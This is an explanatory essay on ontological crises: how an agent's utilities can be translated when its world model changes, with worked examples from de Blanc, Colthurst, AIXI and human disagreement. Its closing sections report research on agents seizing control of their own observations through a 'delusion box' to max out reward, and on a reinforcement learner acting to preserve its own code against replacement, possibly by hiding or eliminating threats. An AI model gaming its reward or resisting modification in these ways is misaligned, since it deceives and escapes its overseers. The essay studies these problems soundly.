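# Ontological crises and the aggregation of preferences across different metaphysical views

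## What is an ontological crisis, and how does it resemble disagreement between people?

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent, whether a person or a machine, changes its picture of what the world contains and its values are not well defined in the new picture. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a simple example. An artificial agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In its physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so a programmer can define the goal as a condition on their movement. The agent then adopts a quantum model. Atoms are neither sharply bounded nor basic in this model, which may not refer to them at all. The agent's goal has not changed, but it refers to things that its model no longer contains.

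A related problem arises when two people disagree about what exists, such as gods, spirits, or a self that persists through time. They may still have to make a decision together, and what one of them wants can depend on things the other does not believe in. Stating either problem exactly requires some vocabulary from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome.

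### Utilities, credences and a missing domain

Here, an agent's ontology means the set of things and states in its model of the world. A state is one way the world might be according to that model. A utility function assigns numbers to states or outcomes, with higher numbers for those the agent values more. A credence is the probability the agent gives to a claim. In *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson summarise the orthodox theory of choice, on which an agent facing uncertain results should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by the agent's credence that the option will bring it.

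Take the heating agent while it still believes in classical physics. Its target is 20 degrees. It gives credence 0.7 to a mild night and 0.3 to a cold one, and it can run its heater high or low. On a cold night the high setting hits the target (utility 1), and on a mild night it leaves the region slightly too warm (utility 0.8). The low setting hits the target on a mild night and leaves the region far too cold on a cold one (utility 0). So

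$$EU(\text{high}) = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86$$

$$EU(\text{low}) = 0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 1 = 0.70$$

and the agent runs the heater high, even though a mild night is more likely.

Every term in those sums is a credence multiplied by a utility. After the change of physics, the agent still has credences, because the quantum model gives probabilities for what will follow from each setting, probably better ones than before. But the domain of its utility function, the set of things to which the function assigns values, contains only arrangements of moving atoms and not the states of the quantum model. In the sum for the high setting, the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 now have no utilities to multiply, so the agent cannot calculate the sum or rank the two settings.

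Quantum systems have temperatures too, and an engineer, knowing what the heating was for, would switch to the quantum definition without hesitation. The agent has only a list of numbers attached to atomic motions, and that list does not determine which quantum quantity should replace those motions.

It is easy to mistake a missing utility for a utility of zero. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model consists of everyday objects with shapes and colours, and its utility function takes a list of such objects as input. A prankster upgrades the model to modern particle physics, the utility function returns a domain error, and the robot crashes. That is the plain case of a missing utility. Suppose the robot's builders had guarded against the crash with a rule that every unfamiliar state gets the same utility,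 $c$. Let $q$ be the robot's credence in the new physics, and suppose that its actions do not affect which physics is true. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

$$EU(a) = q\,c + (1-q)\,EU_{\text{old}}(a)$$

where $EU_{\text{old}}(a)$ is the expected utility of the action on the assumption that the old model is right. The term $q\,c$ is the same for every action, so it drops out of every comparison. The ranking depends entirely on the old model, even if the robot's credence in that model is one in a million.

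*Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes such a case. An imaginary machine has the goal of turning as much matter as possible into diamond. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, so they define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and treat carbon atoms as a basic kind of object. Experiments then reveal nuclear physics. The commonsense response would be for the machine to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, and carry on. The article calls this step utility rebinding but gives no formula for it. The machine as the programmers defined it instead acts for the sake of whatever remote possibilities still contain basic carbon atoms, such as a universe of classical atoms in which a giant computer simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the machine's sensors. It is unclear how such a machine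 would behave in our world.

An agent that never revised its ontology would avoid ontological crises, but de Blanc points out that such an agent would not be very powerful. People cannot avoid these crises that way either. Wei Dai observes that everyday human thinking treats oneself, other people and lifeless matter as basic, and that human values seem to apply to those. In this model, the amount of pain someone feels works like a label attached to the person. A list of particles with their positions and velocities has no such labels, and nobody knows how to rewrite human values so that they apply to it.

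### Changes that look alike from outside

If the heating agent switches off its heater, an onlooker cannot tell from that alone why it did so. The agent may have learned that the night will be warm, thought of something new, entered an ontological crisis, or stopped wanting the region to be at 20 degrees. The table compares these four changes and gives an example of each.

| Example | Possible states | Credences | Utilities |
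|---|---|---|---|
| A child learns that there is no cake | Unchanged | Shift | Unchanged |
| A tenant realises that the landlord might sell | Longer or finer list | Must now cover the new possibilities | Kept for old possibilities, needed for new ones |
| The heating agent adopts quantum physics | Replaced | Attach to the new states | Attach only to the discarded states |
| An adult loses the taste for a childhood dish | Unchanged | Unchanged | Change |

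The child's mother had promised to bake a cake but was too busy. The evening is worse than the child had hoped, but "no cake tonight" was among the possibilities all along, with a low utility, and the news only raises the child's credence in it. In such a case, a preference may change while the values behind it stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* gives the example of someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well stop preferring that toothpaste, though she dislikes cavities as much as before. The entry also describes a 1977 model by Richard Jeffrey that fits this pattern. In the model, the utilities of fully specified worlds stay fixed, and the agent's attitudes to everything less specific follow from how probable those worlds are.

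Awareness growth happens when an agent comes to consider a possibility that was absent from her list. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. In their example, a tenant is choosing between renting and buying a flat, and at first she considers only whether the rent will go up. When she realizes that the landlord might sell, her list expands, because a sale is incompatible with everything already on it. When she hears that interest rates may rise, which matters to her only if she buys, her list becomes finer, because a possibility such as "buy, and rents go up" splits in two according to what happens to the rates. In both cases she needs utilities for the new outcomes, which she can usually supply without much trouble because they contain more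 or less of what she already values, such as money and a secure home.

Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues note in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action fix all the possible states in advance and let preferences change only when beliefs do, whereas preferences can also change when an unforeseen possibility comes to light. Possibilities can also be removed. Steele and Stefánsson, who leave such cases out of their model for simplicity, mention a believer in homeopathy who discovers that it has no physical effect and strikes it off the list of physical treatments. This causes her little trouble, because she wanted to be well, and "well" is still on her list. The heating agent, however, has lost the entries its utilities were attached to, which is why replacing an ontology can cause a crisis when merely enlarging one seldom does.

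People's values can change without any new information. People outgrow the pleasures of childhood, and it would be odd to insist that they have merely learned something about those pleasures. George Stigler and Gary Becker came close to that view in 1977. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that addiction, habit and fashion, which look like changes of preference, are compatible with stable preferences and a change in prices, income or information. Models of this kind are too restricted to cover every case, according to the same entry. The difference between a change of values and a change of information matters in practice for an agent in an ontological crisis. If the heating agent has stopped valuing warmth, there is nothing to repair, except from the point of view of whoever wanted the region warm. But its old values are still relevant to what it should do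 next if it has lost track of what warmth is, and the question is then how to translate them. De Blanc's method does this using the structure of the two models.

### Ada and Ben

Ada and Ben, two imaginary cousins, must decide whether their family will hold a rite for its ancestors. Ada gives credence 0.9 to the claim that ancestral spirits exist and are aware of us. Ben gives it 0.1. The rite takes a day and costs some money. If Ada votes for it and Ben votes against it, the vote is a tie, so they need some way to weigh what each wants. In trying to do this, they face a problem similar to the heating agent's.

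Suppose they try to draw up a single table for the decision, with the options down the side and the possible states along the top. Ada's utilities are defined over states that include spirits, because she cares whether the ancestors are content or feel forgotten. Ben's are defined over states of the living, such as who comes, what it costs, and whether the relatives quarrel. If the columns describe only living people and money, Ada's utility function has no input, just as the heating agent's had none after the change of physics. If the columns include the moods of dead grandparents, Ben has to assign a number to "grandmother's spirit is hurt", and he may never have formed a preference about that. In both problems, the values are defined over one set of states, but the decision has to be made using another.

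The cousins may not differ in ontology at all. Ben gives the claim a probability of 0.1, so he understands it well enough to bet on it. Wei Dai raises a similar doubt about loss of faith in God, which the LessWrong wiki page *Ontological crisis* gives as a clear human example of such a crisis. In Wei Dai's view, an ontology without gods is a special case of an ontology with gods, in which the number of gods is zero, and moving between the two is a tiny change compared with moving to a world of particles. By the same reasoning, Ben's world is Ada's with zero spirits. The cousins then share a list of states and disagree about probabilities, like two children who disagree about whether there will be cake.

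That seems right if contented ancestors are one good thing among several for Ada, but wrong if she holds that their approval makes everything else in the family's life worth doing. Setting the number of spirits to zero would then remove the standard by which she valued the meals, the house and the marriages, and she would have to work out afresh what those are worth. Ben's side could also be harder if he thought that "aware of us" made no sense when said of the dead, because he would then have no credence to report, not even a low one.

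The two problems can share a form, but they differ in a way that matters for any solution. The heating agent now regards its old model as a mistake, useful only as a guide to what the utilities used to mean, so the translation clearly runs from the old model to the new one. Ada still holds her view, and restating her wish in Ben's terms, as a wish to see the family together or to mourn properly, would settle the metaphysical question against her. She could do the same to him by saying that he would want the ancestors content if he knew they were there. Experiments moved the heating agent from one physics to another, but there may be no observation that would change either cousin's mind. The cousins also have separate sets of values, which could conflict even if they agreed completely about spirits.

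The contrast is less sharp when the single agent is unsure which model is right. De Blanc expects that in practice an agent would spread its probability over many ontologies rather than switch from one to the next. An agent with credence 0.9 in quantum physics and 0.1 in classical physics must compare utilities over two different sets of states, and it needs a common scale for them. Ada faces this problem even on her own, because she gives credence 0.1 to a world without spirits and must have some idea of what the rite is worth there. But she can make that calculation with her own credences, and Ben would make it with the weights reversed.

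## Can a utility function be translated from an old model of the world into a new one?

An agent that adopts a new model can keep using its old utility function if it has a translation map, a rule that matches states of the new model with states of the old one. To evaluate a new state, the agent finds the matching old state and uses its utility. De Blanc proposed a way to compute such a map from the two models alone, without anyone judging what in the new model corresponds to what in the old.

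He intended the method for programmers, who would write a utility function for a simple ontology that they understood. Before anyone switched the agent on, software would translate the function into every other ontology the agent might come to accept. He called the method ad hoc and hoped it would prompt others to find better ones. He also considered giving the agent goals about its own observations, which would need no translation, but found that unsatisfactory because builders care about what happens in the environment.

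### Finite state models

The method applies to one kind of ontology, the finite state model, which has a finite number $n$ of hidden states that the agent does not observe directly. At each time step, the agent performs one of a fixed set of actions, the model enters a state (possibly the same one as before), and the agent receives one of a fixed set of sensor readings. The next state depends on the action and the current state, the reading depends only on the current state, and both can involve chance.

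Each action $x$ has an $n \times n$ transition matrix $T^x$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that action $x$ takes the agent from state $j$ to state $i$. The output matrix $A$ has a row for each sensor reading and a column for each state, and each entry is the probability of that reading in that state. Every column in these matrices is a probability distribution, so they are stochastic matrices as nLab, an online mathematics reference, defines the term.

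De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes is four squares long. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into the wall at either end. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither, so the two inner squares look the same to it. In the table below, each column stands for the square the agent is on. The first four rows are the matrix $T_0^L$ for moving left, and the last three are the output matrix $A_0$, where the subscript 0 marks the old model.

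| | On square 1 | On square 2 | On square 3 | On square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left leads to square 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left leads to square 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left leads to square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Left leads to square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensors read "left end" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensors read "neither end" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensors read "right end" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column for square 2 has a 1 in the top row because a move left from square 2 leads to square 1.

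### The map and the fit

The old utility function $U$ takes old states as input, so the map has to run from the new model $O_1$ back to the old model $O_0$. De Blanc writes it as $\phi: O_1 \to O_0$. The new utility function is the composition $U \circ \phi$, which means applying $\phi$ first and $U$ second. The map can be probabilistic, so that a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.5 and to another with probability 0.5. As a matrix, $\phi$ has a row for each old state and a column for each new one, and the utility of new state $j$ is an average of old utilities:

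$$U_1(j) = \sum_i U_0(i)\,\phi_{ij}$$

De Blanc sets three requirements for $\phi$. First, it should depend only on the structure of the two models, meaning how states lead to one another and to sensor readings, and not on the names of the states. Second, if the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for those names, $\phi$ should be an isomorphism that matches each state with its exact counterpart. Third, if the models are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should nearly be an isomorphism. The third requirement matters most in practice, since no agent needs to replace its model with a renamed copy. De Blanc argues for it on the grounds that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the other.

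Isomorphisms are reversible, so he adds a second map from old states to distributions over new ones. He calls it $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not exactly undo $\phi$. He then borrows the computer science notion of bisimulation, which here means that either model can simulate the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict the result of moving left in the new model but can calculate only with the old one. It translates its current new state into old states with $\phi$, applies $T_0^L$, and translates the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. If the maps are good, the combined matrix $\phi^{-1} T_0^L \phi$ will be close to $T_1^L$. The same should hold for every action, and in the opposite direction, when the agent uses the new model to make predictions in the old one. The two models should also give similar sensor readings, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ close to $A_0$.

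De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution $q$ approximates another, $p$:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two are the same. If $p$ gives some result probability 1 and $q$ gives it one half, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If $q$ gives that result probability zero, the divergence is infinite. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns, treating the models' own matrices as the true distributions $p$ and the translated ones as the approximations $q$. The best pair of maps is the one that minimises

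$$\sum_{x} D_{KL}(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D_{KL}(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_{x} D_{KL}(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D_{KL}(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The sensor terms here differ from those in the paper's printed formula, which compares $A_1$ with $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $A_0$ with $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$. Neither product is defined in the corridor example. The first fails because $\phi^{-1}$ has four columns, one for each old square, while $A_0\phi$ has three rows, one for each reading. In the paper's prose, De Blanc compares $A_0\phi$ with $A_1$, and the formula above does the same.

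### Four squares become five

The agent now discovers that the corridor has five squares. Its goal was to stand at the right end. De Blanc's intuition is that the agent should still stand at the right end or, "stretching plausibility a bit", one step short of it.

He looked for the maps by hill-climbing. The program starts with random numbers in both matrices, makes small changes, and keeps those that improve the fit. It found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves, though some quite different pair may fit better. This was the best $\phi$ from ten runs, with its rows and columns labelled:

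| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and squares 2 and 4 correspond to the old inner squares. The middle square corresponds about equally to both old inner squares. An agent whose goal is the right end has old utilities $(0,0,0,1)$, so its new utilities are the bottom row of the matrix, $(0,0,0,0,1)$. It therefore still goes to the right end.

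That test was easy because the sensors alone would have been enough to translate the goal. The right end has its own sensor reading, so the term comparing $A_1$ with $A_0\phi$ is zero only if $\phi$ matches the right end of one model with the right end of the other and nothing else.

A goal that distinguishes the two inner squares is harder to translate. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. De Blanc does not work out this case, but his matrix converts the old utilities, $(0,1,0,0)$, into its second row, $(0,1,0.503,0,0)$. The middle square is now worth about half as much as square 2. This makes no difference to an agent that can walk about freely, because it will go to square 2 anyway. But suppose the agent has to choose between the middle square for certain and a coin toss that puts it on square 2 or at the right end. The middle square has a utility of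 0.503 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent takes the middle square. It would have tossed the coin if the middle square's utility had been 0.49.

The old utilities cannot justify 0.503 or any other figure, because they are equally consistent with two reasons the agent might have had for wanting the second square. If it wanted to be one step from the left wall, then the new square 2 is exactly what it wanted, and the middle square should get nothing. If it wanted to be a third of the way along, no new square is in the right place, because square 2 is a quarter of the way along and the middle square is halfway.

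The figure comes from de Blanc's measure of fit, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let $t$ be the share of the middle square that $\phi$ assigns to old square 2, with the rest going to old square 3. If $t = 1$, the old model treats an agent on the middle square as standing on old square 2. A move left then takes it to old square 1, which de Blanc's $\phi^{-1}$ translates as new square 1. But the agent has actually moved to new square 2, which had a predicted probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite. If $t = 0$, the same thing happens on a move right. Adjusting $\phi^{-1}$ to suit $t = 1$ makes the sum finite, but an even split still fits better, with a sum of about 6.79 compared with at least 7.27 or so for $t = 1$.

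The formula does not settle where the middle square goes if total variation distance replaces the divergence. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, and it is never more than 1. If the other four squares stay where de Blanc's $\phi$ puts them, the lowest possible sum is exactly 4 whatever the value of $t$, so assigning the middle square entirely to old square 2, entirely to old square 3, or to any mixture of the two fits equally well. In a 2011 LessWrong discussion thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why he had chosen this divergence, since it is not symmetric. The paper does not explain the choice, although it determines how much the middle square is worth to the agent that wants the second square.

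De Blanc also observes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true for the ends of the corridor but not for the middle square. Translating the middle square to the four-square model and back gives a probability of 0.276 for the middle square, 0.360 for square 2 and 0.355 for square 4. Some loss is unavoidable because a model with four squares cannot fully distinguish five positions.

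### Colthurst's objections

Colthurst (2013) raises two objections in *Thoughts on "Ontological Crises"*, a reply to the paper that later appeared on LessWrong. The smaller one is that the agent should not have to construct $\phi$, because evidence strong enough to change its ontology will usually also suggest a mapping. When physicists adopted special relativity, they learned that relative velocities cannot exceed the speed of light, and the theory also gave them a rule for combining velocities. The objection seems right for theories that people build as corrections of older ones, but it is less clear for the corridor. An agent that walks from wall to wall and counts five squares learns that its old model was wrong, but not which of the three inner squares correspond to the old two.

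His larger objection is that $U \circ \phi$ may be the wrong utility function even when $\phi$ is right. Suppose the world is a line with positions 0 to 9, and the agent's utility equals its position. The agent then discovers that there are really 100 positions, 0 to 99, ten for each old one. The natural map drops the last digit, so the new utility is a step function that rises by 1 between positions 9 and 10 and then stays flat through 19. The agent presumably wanted to get as far along the line as possible, and something like $x/10$, where $x$ is the new position, would express that better.

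A reader commented under the post that $\phi$ is probabilistic, so utilities in the new model are averages and need not jump. The corridor matrix partly supports this. If the old squares have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that further right is always better, the new utilities are 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3. Utility rises with every step to the right, but the two middle steps add only about half as much as the steps at the ends. Evenly spaced utilities would have been 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. On Colthurst's longer line, one step in the new model might cover only a tenth of an old step, and de Blanc lists time steps of different sizes among the problems he leaves open.

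Colthurst proposes instead that the designer specify a prior, a probability distribution over all the utility functions the agent might have on the new states. The agent then picks the most probable function that satisfies a constraint. For each old state, the new utilities of the states that map to it must average to the old utility. On his line, the average over positions 10 to 19 has to be 1. His suggestion of $x/10$ averages 1.45 there, so it does not quite satisfy the constraint, but $x/10 - 0.45$ does, and subtracting a constant from every utility does not change the agent's choices.

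Colthurst calls the source of the prior "meta-preferences". His examples are preferences for smooth functions (where states one step apart have similar utilities), for functions that respect the symmetries of the world, and for functions that a short, fast program can compute. He adds that naming these preferences does not explain how to construct them, and that the robot's designer is responsible for supplying good ones. His approach could deal with the staircase, and it makes clear that some judgement about the new states has to come from outside the old utility function. De Blanc's method also needs such a judgement, which comes from the choice of divergence.

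### When several maps fit equally well

Suppose an agent lives on a ring of four unmarked squares. It can step clockwise or anticlockwise, its sensors give the same reading everywhere, and its goal is to stand on one particular square. It then adopts a new model that is also a ring of four unmarked squares. Rotating the ring doesn't change the transition or output matrices, so $\phi$ can match the favoured square with any of the four new ones, as long as it rotates the other squares by the same amount. All four maps fit perfectly, with a sum of exactly zero. A hill-climbing search would stop at whichever one it reached, so the square the agent went to stand on would depend on the random numbers the search started from.

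De Blanc's requirements conflict in this case. If $\phi$ may depend only on structure, it has to treat all four squares alike, and the only map that does so spreads each new square evenly over the old ones. Every square then has a utility of 0.25, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. But De Blanc also requires $\phi$ to be an isomorphism when the models are isomorphic, as they are here, and this map is not an isomorphism.

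A dab of paint on one square would solve the problem, if both models recorded it and the sensors could detect it. The agent's memory might also solve it, because an agent that knows it is standing on its favoured square when it changes models can keep track of that square. But de Blanc's sum contains only the transition and output matrices, and omits the agent's beliefs about where it is. He was uneasy about separating an agent's uncertainty about which model is right from its uncertainty about which state it is in. He suggested that one could instead write a single model, give utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest.

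The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, which de Blanc treats as fixed properties of its body. Real changes of ontology often come with new instruments. If the heating agent acquires a spectrometer when it adopts quantum physics, $A_1$ has more rows than $A_0\phi$, so the formula cannot compare them.

Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from numerical rewards, gives some idea of what relaxing the assumption about actions requires. Researchers in that field use measures of bisimulation to tell how alike two states are. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) describes two equally valuable states, where the best action is $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. The ordinary measure pairs actions by name and puts the states far apart. A looser version, lax bisimulation, can match $a$ in one state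 with $b$ in the other, which reduces the distance to zero. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a second map, between actions, to transfer a policy from one model to another with a different set of actions. De Blanc's method would need something similar, which would also give it more ways to go wrong. In a corridor whose two ends looked the same, an agent free to match "left" with "right" could find a perfect fit that swapped the two ends.

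Another obstacle is that De Blanc's method is not computationally tractable for large ontologies, as he acknowledges. The two maps in the corridor example have 40 entries in total. A model of twenty switches, each on or off, has about a million states, and a pair of maps between two such models has about two trillion entries. Measures from reinforcement learning that take the worst case over all actions also require a lot of computation, according to *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026). The search already finds several local optima in the corridor example, where the models have only four and five squares, so in a large model it could easily stop at a poor one and leave the agent with the wrong goals.

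### Similar structure, different value

The hardest assumption to defend seems to be that states which behave alike should have similar utilities. The usual definition of bisimulation in reinforcement learning does not rely on it. Under that definition, given in *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022), two states are equivalent only if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. Because rewards are included, researchers can prove that states which are close by measures based on this definition have similar values. De Blanc has to leave rewards out because the agent does not know the value of the new states, so his sum has no such guarantee. It also counts every state equally. In a model with a thousand states, a poor match for one of them may hardly affect the total, even if that state is the only one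 the agent cares about.

A translation can seem wrong even when the two models match perfectly. Suppose that Ada, who wanted the family to hold a rite for its ancestors, comes to share her cousin Ben's view that there are no spirits. A much simplified version of her old model has two states, "rite held, ancestors content" and "no rite, ancestors hurt". Her new model has "rite held" and "no rite". The spirits never affected anything she could observe, so the two models are isomorphic, and $\phi$ has to match "rite held, ancestors content" with "rite held". She would then value the rite exactly as much as she did when she thought it comforted her grandmother. She might, since people who lose their faith sometimes keep its rituals for other reasons, but she might also decide that the rite has lost its point, and the method does not allow for that. De Blanc expected few people to object to his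 requirement about isomorphic models, except as irrelevant, but Ada could object that it gives the wrong answer.

*Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, gives an example from physics. A programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms builds an AI on the principle that only people who exist now matter morally, and then dies, leaving nobody to correct it. Later the AI adopts relativity, in which observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are happening "now". The blogger guesses that the closest translation of the old rule would use the time coordinate of the AI's own reference frame. Two copies of the AI moving at very different speeds could disagree by centuries about when people in a distant galaxy began to matter, even if they agreed on all the facts. Those people could also gain and lose moral relevance as the Earth rotated.

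The blogger lists several other possible solutions, such as fixing one standard reference frame for everybody, or working out why the programmer had adopted the principle and guessing what he would have chosen instead. The blogger finds them all somewhat counterintuitive. To guess what the programmer would have chosen, the AI would need to know his reasons, and a utility function does not contain them. A commenter in the 2011 thread wrote that choosing and upgrading ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms seemed "doomed or at least highly premature".

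People manage some changes of this kind without an algorithm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that human values survive major changes in physical theory because they are about things like tables and chairs and are not defined in terms of the underlying physics. De Blanc thought that anyone building an agent to serve human values should find out how people reinterpret those values when their own ontology changes.

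## Can an agent avoid the crisis by valuing only its own observations?

An agent that changes its model of the world usually keeps its sensors. The heating agent still has the same thermometer after it learns quantum physics. Suppose its utility function gives 1 to a reading of 20 degrees and 0 to any other reading. The new model gives new probabilities for the readings at each heater setting, but the old utilities still apply to those readings, so the agent can go on calculating without a translation map. De Blanc gives AIXI as an example of an agent that avoids the crisis this way.

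### AIXI

AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step it performs an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. It does not start with one model of its environment. It starts with every program that could be producing its observations, and gives a program $q$ that is $|q|$ bits long the weight $2^{-|q|}$. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore starts with about a thousand times the weight. Programs whose output conflicts with what the agent has observed drop out. The probability of a history $h$ of actions and observations is the total weight of the programs consistent with it:

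$$\xi(h) = \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} 2^{-|q|}$$

AIXI then takes the action $a$ with the highest value $v_t(ha)$, where

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_o \xi(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao), \qquad v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a v_t(ha)$$

Here $ha$ is the history $h$ followed by action $a$, and $hao$ adds the next observation $o$. The weight $w$ determines how much each future step counts, and $u(h)$ is the last reward in $h$.

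The programs affect only the probabilities $\xi$. One program may compute the agent's observations by simulating classical atoms, and another by evolving a quantum state. Evidence can shift all the weight from the first to the second, and $u$ will still have a value for every history.

No computer could run AIXI exactly, because its prior is incomputable. It is still a useful test case because, if it does something its designers did not want, the reason is not a lack of ability. AIXI is by definition the upper bound on one measure of intelligence, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes as expected reward over all computable environments, weighted towards the simple ones.

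A change of ontology can threaten even a utility function over histories. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) points out that AIXI makes classical assumptions, including that there is an objective history. An agent that gave up this assumption would lose the domain of its utility function. Another problem is unrelated to physics. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to other utility functions over histories. It notes that some of the agent's programs predict observations for a while and then stop, and that no algorithm can remove them all. The agent therefore needs either a utility for histories that break off or some other rule for the missing probability.

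The choice of how to value interactions that end early can change which action the agent prefers. In one of their examples, action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but each time it has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. If the agent earns nothing more after the interaction ends, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. Another proposal is to ignore predictions that stop and rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. Under that rule, always taking action 2 is worth 2, so the agent prefers it.

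### The delusion box

A larger difficulty is that an agent can often influence its own sensors. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what agents modeled on AIXI would do if they could control their own observations. They do not discuss changes of ontology, but their arguments matter here because they concern utility functions over histories, the kind that survives a change of model.

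They imagine a device, called a delusion box, between the agent and the outside world. The box applies a function $d$ to each observation, so if the world sends $o^e$, the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At first $d$ changes nothing. But each of the agent's actions has two parts, one that acts on the outside world and one that is a program for the box, so the agent can choose a new $d$ at every step. The box stands for any means the agent has of altering its own observations, such as holding a lamp under its thermometer.

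Ring and Orseau compare four agents, which differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations at once |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
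| Knowledge-seeking | A history that its prior made improbable | Does not use it consistently |

Suppose the heating agent is a reinforcement learner that expects an average reward $\bar r$ of 0.5 from honest heating. Let $P$ be its credence that a delusion box exists, and say it is 0.8. Then

$$v(\text{box}) \ge P \times 1 = 0.8$$

$$v(\text{no box}) \le P \times \bar r + (1-P) \times 1 = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$$

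and the agent uses the box. Both lines are generous to honest heating. The first gives no credit for what the agent might earn if it tried the box and there was none, and the second assumes that in a world without a box it would earn the maximum. In general, the agent uses the box at the latest when $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two thirds here. An agent that earned 0.9 by honest work would need a credence of about 0.91. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for $P$ to be as high as the argument requires.

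The goal-seeking agent will use the box at a much lower $P$, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If three observations in a row would count as reaching the goal, and reaching it without the box would take ten steps, using the box is worth at least $P/8$ and working without it is worth at most 1/1024. The agent therefore uses the box if $P$ exceeds 1/128. A reinforcement learner that uses the box can still see the world, because it can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of the observation alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can't, because they have to replace the observations themselves.

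The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can. The output of a program it wrote itself can show at most that the world contains a delusion box. To find out which of the many such worlds it is in, it has to look at what comes from outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best suited to general artificial intelligence, but it is not much use to someone who wants a warm room. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also notes that this type of agent gets distracted by noise in environments that involve chance. A later version, which maximises expected information gain, is meant to tell environments apart instead.

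An agent that values only its own observations may still cause harm. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box then risks being replaced by a version that doesn't keep the reward at 1. They consider a simplified case in which the only possible replacement is a program that permanently sets the box's output to 0. They argue that the optimal reinforcement learner in this case behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, which they suggest it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, for example.

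### How strong are the arguments?

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, remarks that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, though written formally. Ring and Orseau themselves label most of their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent, for instance, concerns a version that already knows the true environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

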